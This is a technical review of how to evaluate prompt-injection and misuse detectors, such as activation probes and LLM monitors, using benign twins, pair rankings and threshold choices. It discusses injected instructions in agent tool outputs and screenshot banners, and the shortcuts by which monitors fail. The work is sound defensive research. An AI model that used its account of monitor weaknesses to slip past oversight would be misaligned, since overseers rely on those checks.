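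These seven numbers gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from the regression's training data, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Against clean twins, the AUROC of all seven fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, staying above 0.5 because injected text still adds length. Against look-alikes, which add a similar amount of text, it was only 0.59 to 0.65.

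The researchers then tested linear probes, trained in the usual way, on six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. In applications seen during training, the median AUROC was 0.99 in the usual test and 0.87 against clean twins. An AUROC of 0.87 is still well above the result from the seven numbers, so the probes do detect something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions.

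Testing on the twins also showed differences between models that did not appear in the usual test. The probes on Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b both had an AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe on gpt-oss-20b caught 90% of attacks and the one on Qwen3.5-9B caught 7%.

### Training on the twins

Twins can also go into the training data. For each attack that used the elaborate format, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a look-alike as harmless examples, along with all the other moments of the clean runs. They also added the attacker's request as plain text, labelled as an attack, so that formatting would not predict the label. Because they had also switched to a regularised logistic regression, they trained that classifier on the usual data for comparison. The table gives medians over the six models. For the rows on new applications,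 they trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two.

| Applications | Probe | AUROC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Seen | New classifier, usual data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Seen | New classifier, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
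| New | Standard | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| New | New classifier, usual data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |

In seen applications, training on matched data removes most of the false alarms and barely reduces detection. All three probes have an AUROC near 1.00 there on the usual test, so a team relying on that test would have had no reason to prefer the probe trained on matched data.

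The two kinds of twin fix different problems. Adding only clean twins to the usual data reduced the share of clean twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12% and left 37% of clean twins flagged. With both, the shares were 16% and 9%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs left 45% of clean twins flagged, so the matched position accounts for much of the improvement.

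Results in new applications were weaker. The probe trained on matched data flagged few twins, but it missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 5% for the standard probe. It was better than the standard probe at ranking these attacks above their twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 versus 0.78. Its scores were generally lower in the new applications, so many attacks fell below 0.5 even though they scored higher than harmless text.

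Moving the threshold helps only some models. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of clean twins in new applications, the matched data raised the share of formatted attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. The matched data made no difference on gpt-oss-20b (91% for both probes) and slightly lowered the share on the two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share rose only from 23% to 31%. Training on three applications instead of two did not close the gap.

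The probe that did better on benign twins did not always catch more attacks. Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, then measured the share of attacks that had fooled the agent that it caught. With thresholds set on outputs from the training applications, the matched-data probe caught a median of 95% of these attacks in seen applications, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain came from the new classifier, which reached 91% with the usual data. In new applications, the matched-data probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When the threshold was instead set on normal outputs from the new application itself, the standard probe caught 87% and the matched-data probe 74%. The researchers explain that such a strict threshold is already above most clean twins' scores, so a weakness on twins matters less there.

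Suppose 1% of tool outputs contain attacks and each flagged output goes to a slower second check. At the default threshold, the standard probe would trigger about 315,000 checks per million outputs in seen applications, compared with about 74,000 for the matched-data probe.

Some of the improvement may not carry over to other attacks. AgentDojo uses the same attacker's bank account or email address throughout an application, so a probe could partly learn to recognise that string. The training look-alikes also used only one attack format. In seen applications, the matched-data probe flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other formats, compared with 11% in the format it had trained on. The study did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

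A simple text classifier shows why testing against one kind of twin is not enough. Kale and Vishwanath trained it on word counts from the latest tool output, so it had no information about position. With the usual training data, its AUROC against clean twins in seen applications was 0.97, higher than either probe's on that data, but it also flagged 81% of look-alikes. Clean twins contain no formatted block, so a classifier that reacts to the block can rank attacks above them almost perfectly.

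### Replacing the attack with gibberish

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gave Kale and Vishwanath the idea of a baseline that doesn't use the model. The study tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, using recorded web-browsing tasks. In one kind of attack, a banner with a malicious instruction appeared on the screenshot. On 20 test recordings, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR of 0.5% at 95% TPR.

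The result hardly changed when Li and colleagues compared each attacked screenshot only with its clean twins, the clean screenshots from the same steps. The AUROC was 0.997. But a clean screenshot has no banner, so the probe might have been detecting banners in general. To test this, the researchers drew three kinds of harmless banner on the same screenshots, matching the attack banner's position and size, and scored them with the same probe.

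| Banner | AUROC, banner against clean screenshots | AUROC, attack against this banner | Pairs in which the attack scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 | 11 of 20 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 18 of 20 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 20 of 20 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it separated attacks from clean screenshots, but it could not separate attacks from gibberish. Much of the 0.998 therefore seems to reflect the presence of text on a banner, regardless of its meaning. Attacks usually scored higher than the harmless instructions, which is some evidence that meaning matters too.

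These results are uncertain because they come from only 20 pairs. The 95% interval for the gibberish comparison runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction. The study used only five harmless instructions, and the gibberish kept the attacks' punctuation and mix of characters. Li and colleagues designed these controls after seeing the 0.998 result, and they describe their interpretation as exploratory.

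The researchers also tested injections in a page's underlying text and in tool outputs, where the probe had AUROCs of only 0.705 and 0.771. Four numbers about each step gave an AUROC of 1.000 on both, because one of them is the difference in length between a prompt and its own clean version. That difference is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attacked one. A deployed detector would have no clean version to compare with. The result shows that removing text to make a twin can create a new shortcut. It doesn't show that the probe used length, and the probe's much lower AUROC suggests that it didn't use length well.

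### Pair ranking and pooled AUROC

For the harmless-instruction banner, the attack outscored its twin in 18 of 20 pairs, or 90%, but the AUROC was only 0.718. The two results can differ because the pair ranking compares each harmful example only with its own twin, while the pooled AUROC compares it with every twin in the test set.

A small example shows how they come apart. Suppose a detector gives three pairs the following scores:

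| Pair | Harmful example | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The harmful example scores higher in every pair, so the pair ranking is 1.0. The pooled AUROC compares each harmful example with all three twins, which makes nine comparisons. The harmful example at 0.9 outscores all three twins, the one at 0.6 outscores two, and the one at 0.3 outscores one. Six of the nine comparisons are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. The threshold has to be 0.3 or lower to catch all three harmful examples, and at 0.3 the detector also flags two of the three twins.

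For *m* pairs with harmful scores $x_i$ and twin scores $y_i$, the pair ranking is

$$\text{pair ranking} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\mathbf{1}(x_i>y_i)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(x_i=y_i)\right]$$

The pooled AUROC makes *m*² comparisons, and only *m* of them are between an example and its own twin. It is therefore a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{m}\,(\text{pair ranking}) + \frac{m-1}{m}\,(\text{share of other comparisons in the right order})$$

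In the banner test, 18 of the 20 comparisons within pairs were in the right order. The AUROC of 0.718 means that about 287 of all 400 comparisons were in the right order, so about 269 of the 380 comparisons between different screenshots were, or 71%. With 500 pairs, comparisons within pairs would make up only 0.2% of the total.

Even a perfect pair ranking says little about the pooled AUROC. If every harmful example outscores its own twin, the lowest harmful score must be above at least one twin, the next lowest above at least two, and so on. At least *m*(*m* + 1)/2 comparisons are then in the right order, so the AUROC is at least

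$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2m}$$

With three pairs this is 0.67, so the example is the worst case. With 500 pairs it is 0.501, barely above chance.

The gap arises because the topic, the application or the rest of the conversation moves both scores in a pair up or down together. We can model this by giving each pair a shared random component with standard deviation τ, and each member its own independent component with standard deviation σ. Harm raises the score by δ. Within a pair, the shared component cancels, but between pairs it adds to the noise. If both components are normally distributed,

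$$\text{pair ranking} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}}\right)$$

The approximation ignores the few comparisons within pairs. With δ chosen to give a pair ranking of 0.95, the AUROC falls as the shared component grows:

| τ divided by σ | Pair ranking | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
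| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Pairing can make a detector's result look worse when the detector tends to score the harmless version above the injected one. Li and colleagues also compared injected page text and tool outputs with harmless text of roughly the same length. The pooled AUROC was 0.355 for page text and 0.362 for tool outputs. The harmless version scored higher in 70% of page-text pairs and 85% of tool-output pairs, so the fraction of pairs ranked correctly was at most 0.30 and 0.15, respectively.

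Uncertainty in the pair ranking depends on the number of independent pairs. If 18 of 20 independent pairs are ranked correctly, the exact binomial interval runs from 68% to 99%. Pairs that share a twin are not independent. In Kale and Vishwanath's training data for seen applications, one clean moment often served as the twin of several attacks, so 445 to 584 attacks had only 111 to 139 different clean twins. For their test results, they resampled whole user tasks and attacker tasks, which accounts for this overlap. With this resampling, the standard probe's AUROC of 0.80 on Qwen3.5-9B has an interval from 0.72 to 0.89.

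### Agents that refuse at the last moment

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports an almost perfect pair ranking alongside a very high false-alarm rate. The researchers tested language-model monitors that read an agent's session and score its messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. In many sessions, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The researchers built 582 benign twins by copying each harmful session up to the point where the agent commits to the final goal, and having the agent refuse instead.

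One monitor, based on Gemma 4, judges the agent's current action in the context of the whole conversation. At the deciding message, it scored the harmful action above the refusal in 561 of the 582 pairs and tied the other 21. Counting each tie as half, the pair ranking is 571.5/582, or 0.982. Yet at a threshold that flags at most 10% of ordinary harmless sessions, it flagged about four fifths of the twins (the paper gives 79% in one place and 83% in another).

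The pair ranking compares single messages, but a session counts as flagged if any of its messages reaches the threshold. In most twins, a message before the refusal had already reached it, and the refusal doesn't remove the flag. On a later set of 548 such pairs, Pramod and colleagues copied the scores of the shared messages into the twin. A session's score is its highest message score, so whenever the harmful session's highest score came from a message before the refusal, the twin scored at least as high. The AUROC for whole sessions was 0.584.

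Some of these flags are correct. In one session, the agent sends a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back, and much later mails the stolen data to the attacker. A twin that refuses only the last step still contains a real phishing attack. Pramod and colleagues therefore also built twins in which the agent refuses at its first harmful step. The monitor's false-positive rate on these was 47%, nearly five times the 10% it was allowed on ordinary sessions, and its AUROC against them was 0.834.

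Whether a session is a benign twin also depends on how the researchers define harm. Pramod and colleagues have a separate set of sessions in which the agent reads an injected instruction. It obeys the instruction in the harmful sessions and ignores the same instruction in the benign ones. On this set, a monitor that judges the whole conversation's intent had an AUROC of 0.521, while one that judges the agent's actions had 0.985. On the split-up requests, the two were nearly equal, at 0.960 and 0.952. Kale and Vishwanath count a moment as positive whenever the agent has just read injected text, whether or not it obeys, so they would label an attack even in the sessions that Pramod and colleagues count as benign. A monitor can therefore notice the injections and still have an AUROC near 0.5 on this set, because the harmful and benign sessions both contain them.

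### What a matched sample estimates

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when they match healthy people to patients by age or clinic. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes an ROC curve adjusted for such features, called covariates. The area under this curve is the probability that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person with the same covariate value.

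To estimate this area, they compare each patient with the healthy people who have the same covariate value, find the fraction who score lower than the patient, and average these fractions over all patients. If each patient has exactly one match, the fraction is 1 when the patient scores higher, 0 when the match does, and one half when they tie, so the average is the pair ranking. Benign twins fit this framework if we treat everything the two members of a pair have in common as the covariate.

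Janes and colleagues don't consider the area under the ROC curve clinically relevant, because doctors don't have to decide which of two people is ill. Similarly, a safety detector receives prompts one at a time, without a prompt's twin to compare it with.

They also use simulated data from two clinics to show that pooling can make a test look better or worse than it is. Healthy people score higher in one clinic than in the other, but the test separates patients from healthy people equally well in both. When patients make up 83% of those tested in the high-scoring clinic and 36% in the other, the pooled ROC curve is better than the curve for either clinic, because knowing the clinic helps to predict who is ill. When patients make up half of those tested in both clinics, the pooled curve is worse than either. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy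 Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, give a real example of inflated accuracy. Levels of the prostate-cancer marker PSA rise with age, and patients with prostate cancer tend to be older, so part of the marker's apparent accuracy comes from age.

The usual test for injections resembles the clinics with unequal shares of patients, because attacks occur at particular moments and the moment helps predict the label. A set of twins resembles the clinics with equal shares. Janes and Pepe explain that matching alone doesn't adjust for the matched features, and that a pooled curve from a matched study is a downward-biased estimate of the adjusted curve. In a separate paper, *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, they call adjustment for those features essential.

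A pooled AUROC on twins is therefore a poor estimate of the pair ranking, and neither of them estimates the AUROC in ordinary use. Suppose that 90% of harmful prompts in real traffic are about computer security, as are 10% of harmless ones, and that the rest are about everyday subjects. Consider three detectors:

- The topic detector scores 1 for any security prompt and 0 for any other.
- The action detector ignores the topic. It scores 1 for 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, and 0 for the rest.
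- The combined detector gives 2 points for a security topic and 1 point for a harmful action, which it always recognises.

| Detector | AUROC in ordinary traffic | Pooled AUROC on twins | Pair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Action | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Combined | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The combined detector's pooled AUROC on twins is below 1 because harmless security prompts score higher (2) than harmful everyday prompts (1). The pooled AUROC also depends on which harmful prompts get twins. If 50% of the pairs were about security instead of 90%, it would be 0.75, even though the detector and its ranking within each pair would be the same.

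The topic detector ranks ordinary traffic better than the action detector does, but it ranks twins worse. Its AUROC of 0.90 correctly describes how it would rank this traffic, but that figure would fall if more harmless users began asking about security or if attackers moved to other subjects. The pair ranking of 0.50 shows that its scores carry no information about harm beyond the topic. A team can use twins to test whether a probe responds to the harmful action, but it needs a sample of real traffic to estimate how well the probe will sort next week's prompts. The ordinary benchmark cannot replace that sample, because the positions and lengths that helped in AgentDojo come from how its designers built it.

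Researchers also can't use twins to measure how much a probe would add to a simple topic filter, because the matching has removed the filter's contribution. Janes and Pepe found that matching greatly complicates this kind of estimate. Researchers would instead have to compare the filter alone with the filter and probe together on unmatched traffic.

The adjusted ROC curve has a practical use when the detector can observe the covariate. Each point on the curve corresponds to a set of thresholds, one for each covariate value, that all give the same FPR. For example, a company could set one threshold for its email agent and another for its banking agent. It can't set a separate threshold for each pair of twins, because in real use it has only one member of the pair and doesn't know which one.

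## How to read a false-positive rate measured on benign twins

A deployed detector has to apply the same threshold to a harmful request and to its benign twin. Researchers choose that threshold in one of two ways, which can produce very different false-positive rates.

### Reset and carried-over thresholds

Researchers can reset the threshold on the twin set so that it catches 95% of the harmful members. The share of benign twins flagged is then an ordinary FPR at 95% TPR, and it depends only on how the detector ranks the examples in the set. They can instead keep a threshold that caught 95% of harmful cases in broader data. At that threshold, both the TPR and the FPR on the twin set can take almost any value, because harmful and benign members may both score higher or lower than cases in the broader data.

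In the three pairs from the earlier pair-ranking example, the harmful members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their twins score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Threshold | How it was chosen | TPR | FPR on twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Reset to catch at least 95% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | Carried over | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | Carried over | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | Carried over | 0.33 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, yet the FPR goes from 0 to 1. A carried-over FPR of 0 or 1 therefore doesn't show whether the detector can tell the pairs apart. Readers need the TPR on the same twins to interpret it. If a paper reports an "FPR at 95% TPR" on twins, readers also need to know which data the 95% was measured on.

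### Five probes on seventy pairs

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) applied thresholds set on broad data to benign twins, using five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Schwarz fitted a mean-difference probe on 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Schwarz used another 100 requests from each source to choose the layer and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the harmful scores. At these thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 98% of 320 further AdvBench requests, close to the intended 95%.

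The main twin set has 70 pairs. A language model drafted requests that shared a topic and a similar form but asked for different actions, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. In the paper's example, one person adapts a malicious program for unauthorised use, while another analyses it during an authorised response to an attack. The probes and their thresholds were the same for the broad data and the twins.

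| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, twins | Pair ranking | TPR, twins | FPR, twins | FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.814 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.686 | 0 |

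Under the earlier model, in which pairs have a shared and an independent component, the gaps between pair ranking and pooled AUROC correspond to a shared component 0.9 to 1.5 times as large as the independent one.

The probe on Llama flags all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 twins, an FPR of 0.986. This rate mainly reflects the threshold, which lies below almost every score in the set. At the same threshold, the probe flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, although they were written to sound unsafe. For all five models, the middle 80% of the twins' scores lies entirely above the middle 80% of the XSTest scores.

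Resetting the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful requests would still flag at least half of the benign twins with every model. Schwarz doesn't report the FPR at 95% TPR on the twins, but this lower limit follows from other figures in the paper. Catching 95% of 70 harmful requests allows three misses, and with every model at least four harmful requests score below the median benign twin (17 with Llama and 4 with Qwen 2.5 32B). The reset threshold therefore has to be below that median. The limit is higher for the two Qwen models. Their carried-over thresholds miss four harmful requests, so a reset threshold would have to be lower than those, and its FPR would be at least 0.814 for the 7B model and 0.686 for the 32B model.

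Schwarz did reset the thresholds for a different target, the lowest average of the miss rate and the FPR. The procedure divides the pairs into five groups and tests each one at the threshold picked on the other four. The average error was 0.229 to 0.329, so 32 to 46 of the 140 requests were on the wrong side of the threshold. At the carried-over thresholds, the same average is 0.371 to 0.500. Resetting thus removes between a third and a half of the error. The rest comes from the overlap between the scores of harmful requests and twins, which no single threshold can remove.

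Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only for probes that meet criteria fixed before the evaluation. The probe must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the broad data that falls by more than 0.10 on the twins. It must still order pairs better than chance and have an average error above 0.20 after the reset. Its carried-over threshold must also fail clearly, for example with an FPR above 0.20 on the twins. The 95% confidence interval must lie entirely on the required side of each limit.

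The probes on Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria. The verdict on the two Qwen models was mixed because the interval for the average error extended down to 0.171 for both, and the interval for the loss in AUROC extended down to 0.086 for the 32B model. These two probes were still far from passing, since they flagged 81% and 69% of the twins.

Three other twin sets, of 120, 217 and 43 pairs, gave similar results. The carried-over thresholds caught 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and flagged 47% to 100% of the benign twins.

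### Probes with fewer false alarms

Schwarz also trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same activations and broad data. With thresholds set by the same rule, these classifiers caught 92% to 97% of the further AdvBench requests. Their FPRs on the twins were 0 to 0.214, but they caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests.

On Qwen 2.5 32B, the neural network flagged none of the 70 twins, while the mean-difference probe flagged 48. But the network caught only 20 of the 70 harmful requests, and its AUROC on the twins was slightly lower (0.836 against 0.860). The network's threshold was above most scores in the twin set, while the probe's was below most of them. Reporting only the FPR on twins would have made the network look like a complete solution.

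The logistic regression had a higher AUROC on the twins than the mean-difference probe on every model, by 0.015 to 0.097. After the threshold was reset, its average error was below 0.20 on four of the five models. Much of its poor detection at the carried-over threshold was therefore due to a badly placed threshold.

Classifiers trained on the twins themselves did much better. On the three smallest models, those trained on some pairs and tested on others had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 and average errors of 0.036 to 0.114. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217. The activations contain information that separates these twins, but the probes trained on broad data used it poorly.

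A third source of training data gave results in between. Schwarz fitted two more elaborate probes on a separate collection of about 3,000 labelled requests, covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and set the thresholds to catch 95% of the harmful requests in a held-out part. At these thresholds, the probes flagged one of the 479 harmless requests in that part (0.2%). On the 70 pairs, they flagged 12.9% to 25.7% of the twins and caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests. On the set of 217 pairs, the FPR was lower, at 5.1% to 7.4%, but one probe caught only 56.2% of the harmful requests. Schwarz chose these two methods because they had ranked the twins well, so the probes may do worse on new twins.

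### From twins to ordinary traffic

An FPR of 0.971 on twins doesn't mean that a detector would flag 97% of a company's harmless traffic. If a share *w* of that traffic is twin-like, the overall rate is a weighted mean:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}} = (1-w)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\text{FPR}_{\text{twin}}$$

The probe on Mistral Small 24B flagged 0.4% of XSTest and 97.1% of the twins. Suppose 1% of harmless requests resemble the twins and the rest resemble XSTest. The overall FPR is then 0.99 × 0.004 + 0.01 × 0.971, which is about 0.014. In a million harmless requests, the probe would flag about 4,000 ordinary ones and 9,700 twin-like ones, so twin-like requests would cause about 70% of the false alarms.

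| Twin-like share of harmless traffic | Overall FPR | Share of false alarms from twin-like requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.41% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 71% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 96% |

The shares in the first column are invented, and XSTest is only a stand-in for ordinary traffic. The rate of 0.004 comes from one false alarm in 250 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.022. At that rate, a 1% share of twin-like requests would account for 31% of the false alarms instead of 71%.

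Precision depends just as strongly on the mix of ordinary and twin-like requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe catches 95% of harmful requests, precision is about 19% using the ordinary FPR alone, 6.5% using the mixture and 0.1% using the twin FPR alone. Anyone who puts a twin FPR into the precision formula is assuming that all harmless traffic resembles the twins.

The overall FPR also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. In the illustration, a typical user would rarely notice a detector that flags 0.4% of requests, but a security analyst whose requests all resemble the twins would have nearly all of them flagged.

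A team can weight the two false-positive rates differently when it picks a threshold. Kramár and colleagues minimize a weighted error that gives a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-positive rate on hard negatives. They want to almost never flag ordinary prompts but accept occasional flags on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but a weight of 2 would be too low for a product sold to security teams, because much of its harmless traffic would resemble attacks.

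### Objections to twins

If a company says its probe recognises harmful intent, a high FPR on benign twins at the company's threshold is evidence against that claim, however rare requests like the twins are. Critics can object that twins are unrepresentative because they are designed to be difficult. Schwarz agrees that the pairs are synthetic and do not estimate rates in natural traffic.

Twin-like cases also become common after a first filter. If the probe in the illustration passes its flags to a second check, about 71% of the harmless requests that reach that check are twin-like. If the second check wrongly upholds the flags on 1% of the ordinary harmless requests and 20% of the twin-like ones, its FPR on the requests it receives is about 14.5%, much closer to the twin rate than to the ordinary rate.

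*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) reports a similar pattern in matching company names that belong to one corporate family. Matching systems first select names that share a key, then compare only those. One text-comparison method had an FPR of 0% on random pairs of names, 3.2% on pairs with the same key and 4.6% on pairs that shared a distinctive word. A test with random pairs alone would have missed the errors that occur in practice.

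Another objection is that the text of a request can't show whether the user is authorised. If ten people send the same request and one of them is an attacker, any detector that reads only the text gives all ten the same score, so it must either flag the nine legitimate users as well or miss the attacker. Better probes won't help here. Schwarz suggests using verified evidence, such as the user's role or ownership of the system.

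The objection is weaker for these pairs, because their labels depend only on the action the text requests, including any authorisation it mentions. The classifiers trained on twins also separated most of the pairs using only the request. Unstated authorisation is therefore not the main cause of the probes' errors on the twins, although a detector that classified every twin correctly would still face the ten identical requests.

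The labels may be open to dispute, because people can disagree about whether a request for help with malware analysis is harmless. To test how much this matters, Schwarz had the model GPT-5.6 Sol label all 900 requests from the four sets, one at a time, without the original labels. Its labels matched 97.3% of the harmful labels and 91.1% of the harmless ones. Dropping every pair with a contradicted label left 432 of the 450 pairs, and also dropping those with an uncertain or missing answer left 402. Neither change moved any AUROC by more than 0.024 or any FPR by more than 0.037.

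If six of the 70 twins were really harmful and the Mistral Small probe had flagged all six, its FPR would be 62/64, or 0.969, instead of 0.971. Label errors of this size can't explain a rate near 1.

The audit gives less support to the matching. When the model was shown both members of a pair, it classified them as sharing a topic in 92.9% of presentations, but as having the same form in only 72.1%. No second person labelled the twins, and the model used a rubric based on the same definitions, so it may miss the same errors as Schwarz.

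Wording also helps distinguish benign twins from their harmful counterparts. Schwarz used the twins' labels to train a classifier on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and it had an AUROC of 0.955 on held-out twin pairs. Adding activations to such a text classifier did not measurably improve it on any of the three models tested. Classifiers can therefore do well on these twins without access to a model's internal reasoning, so the success of matched training is weak evidence that a probe has learned to recognise harmful actions in general.

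Word cues within the pairs don't explain the original failure, because they could only make the twins easier to separate, and the probes trained on broad data still flagged most of them. The same kind of word classifier, trained on the broad data, had an AUROC of 0.976 on the broad test and 0.535 on the twins, so a detector needs little more than vocabulary to do well on the broad test. Some of the cues may be legitimate, since a request to analyse a program and a request to spread it naturally use different verbs. Testing on twins from another author, drafted with another model, would help separate the useful cues from the quirks of one dataset. The four sets here were built too similarly to do that.

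### Moving false alarms from one kind of prompt to another

If a detector raises too many false alarms on twins, a team could set its threshold on twins or other difficult harmless prompts instead of on broad data. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, show that this can move the false alarms to other prompts. They tested probes and other activation-based detectors on 15 models, using two kinds of difficult harmless prompt. The first was an ordinary instruction with a violent-sounding word or two, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The second was a harmless request wrapped in the elaborate framing of a jailbreak.

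The harmless prompts don't each have a harmful partner, so they aren't strictly twins. The researchers compared every detector with the model's own refusals, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The model refused a median of 4.5% of all the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The table gives the results for a linear probe that reads the last token of the request and was trained on 2,000 examples per class.

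| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Harmful prompts caught, compared with the model's refusals |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 2.0 percentage points fewer |
| Jailbreak-style only | 7.9 percentage points fewer |
| Alarming words only | 47.1 percentage points more |

When its threshold is set on harmless prompts with alarming words, the probe looks far better than the model's refusals on those prompts. At the same threshold, it flags 59% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, while the model refuses 4% of them. Jailbreak-style prompts make up 56% of the harmless set, so the probe's overall FPR is the weighted mean 0.56 × 0.59 + 0.44 × 0.04, or about 35%.

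The training data probably explain part of this. Much of the probe's harmless training data came from benchmarks of safe requests that sound alarming, so the probe learned to give such requests low scores. A text classifier trained on the same examples did not show the same large gain, which suggests that the probe learned something extra about alarming words. The probe had not learned the same about jailbreak wrapping.

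A threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts had the opposite problem. The researchers chose it so that the probe flagged the same share of these prompts as the model refused, a median of 1%, then applied it to the reworded prompts. Among harmful requests that the model had answered, the probe flagged 72% of those with a persuasive justification and 79% of those in a jailbreak, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. A reader who saw only the detection rates and the nominal 1% false-positive rate would greatly overrate the probe.

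No set of harmless prompts is the hardest for every detector. Schwarz also tested a detector that reads activations while the model writes its answer, on three of the models. It flagged 46% to 74% of the twins and 63% to 70% of XSTest, which caused few false alarms with the mean-difference probes. On two of the three models, it flagged a larger share of XSTest than of the twins.

A low FPR on English benign twins is also no evidence of a low FPR on the same requests in Swahili. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine other languages. One test compared AdvBench with Alpaca, and the other compared XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones. From the first test to the second, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.000 to 0.997 in English, from 0.991 to 0.786 in Swahili, and from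 0.977 to 0.561 in Amharic. Poor translation may account for some of the loss, especially in Amharic, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese, even though the measured quality of their translations was similar.

(Both of these papers quote AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.69 for Schwarz's twins. Those figures don't match the results above and may come from an earlier version of the study.)

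Publishing a separate FPR for each kind of harmless prompt, all at one threshold, would make such shifts visible. A company can then average the rates, weighted by its own estimate of the mix, or choose a threshold that keeps the highest rate within its limit. The second option needs enough prompts of each kind. Schwarz's 70 twins fall into ten categories of seven, and four of the five probes flagged all seven in at least one category, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

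### Resampling whole pairs

When a twin FPR uses a carried-over threshold, its uncertainty depends only on the benign members. If each was built independently of the others, the exact binomial interval applies. The Mistral Small probe flagged 68 of 70 twins, which gives an interval from 0.901 to 0.997.

The harmful members of the pairs determine the reset threshold, and their benign twins determine the FPR at that threshold. The two groups share topics and are not independent samples, so a bootstrap should draw whole pairs, as *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) does with a set of 49 pairs. When it compares two systems, it uses the same draws for both. Each draw needs its own reset threshold.

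Drawing the harmful and harmless requests separately can create test sets that the pairing rules out. In the example with three pairs, every harmful request scores higher than its twin. If whole pairs are drawn, the twin of the lowest-scoring harmful request in the draw is always below the threshold, so the FPR at 95% TPR can never reach 1. If the two groups are drawn separately, a draw may contain the harmful request at 0.3 but only the twins at 0.5 and 0.8, which makes the FPR 1. The FPR is 1 in about 22% of separate draws.

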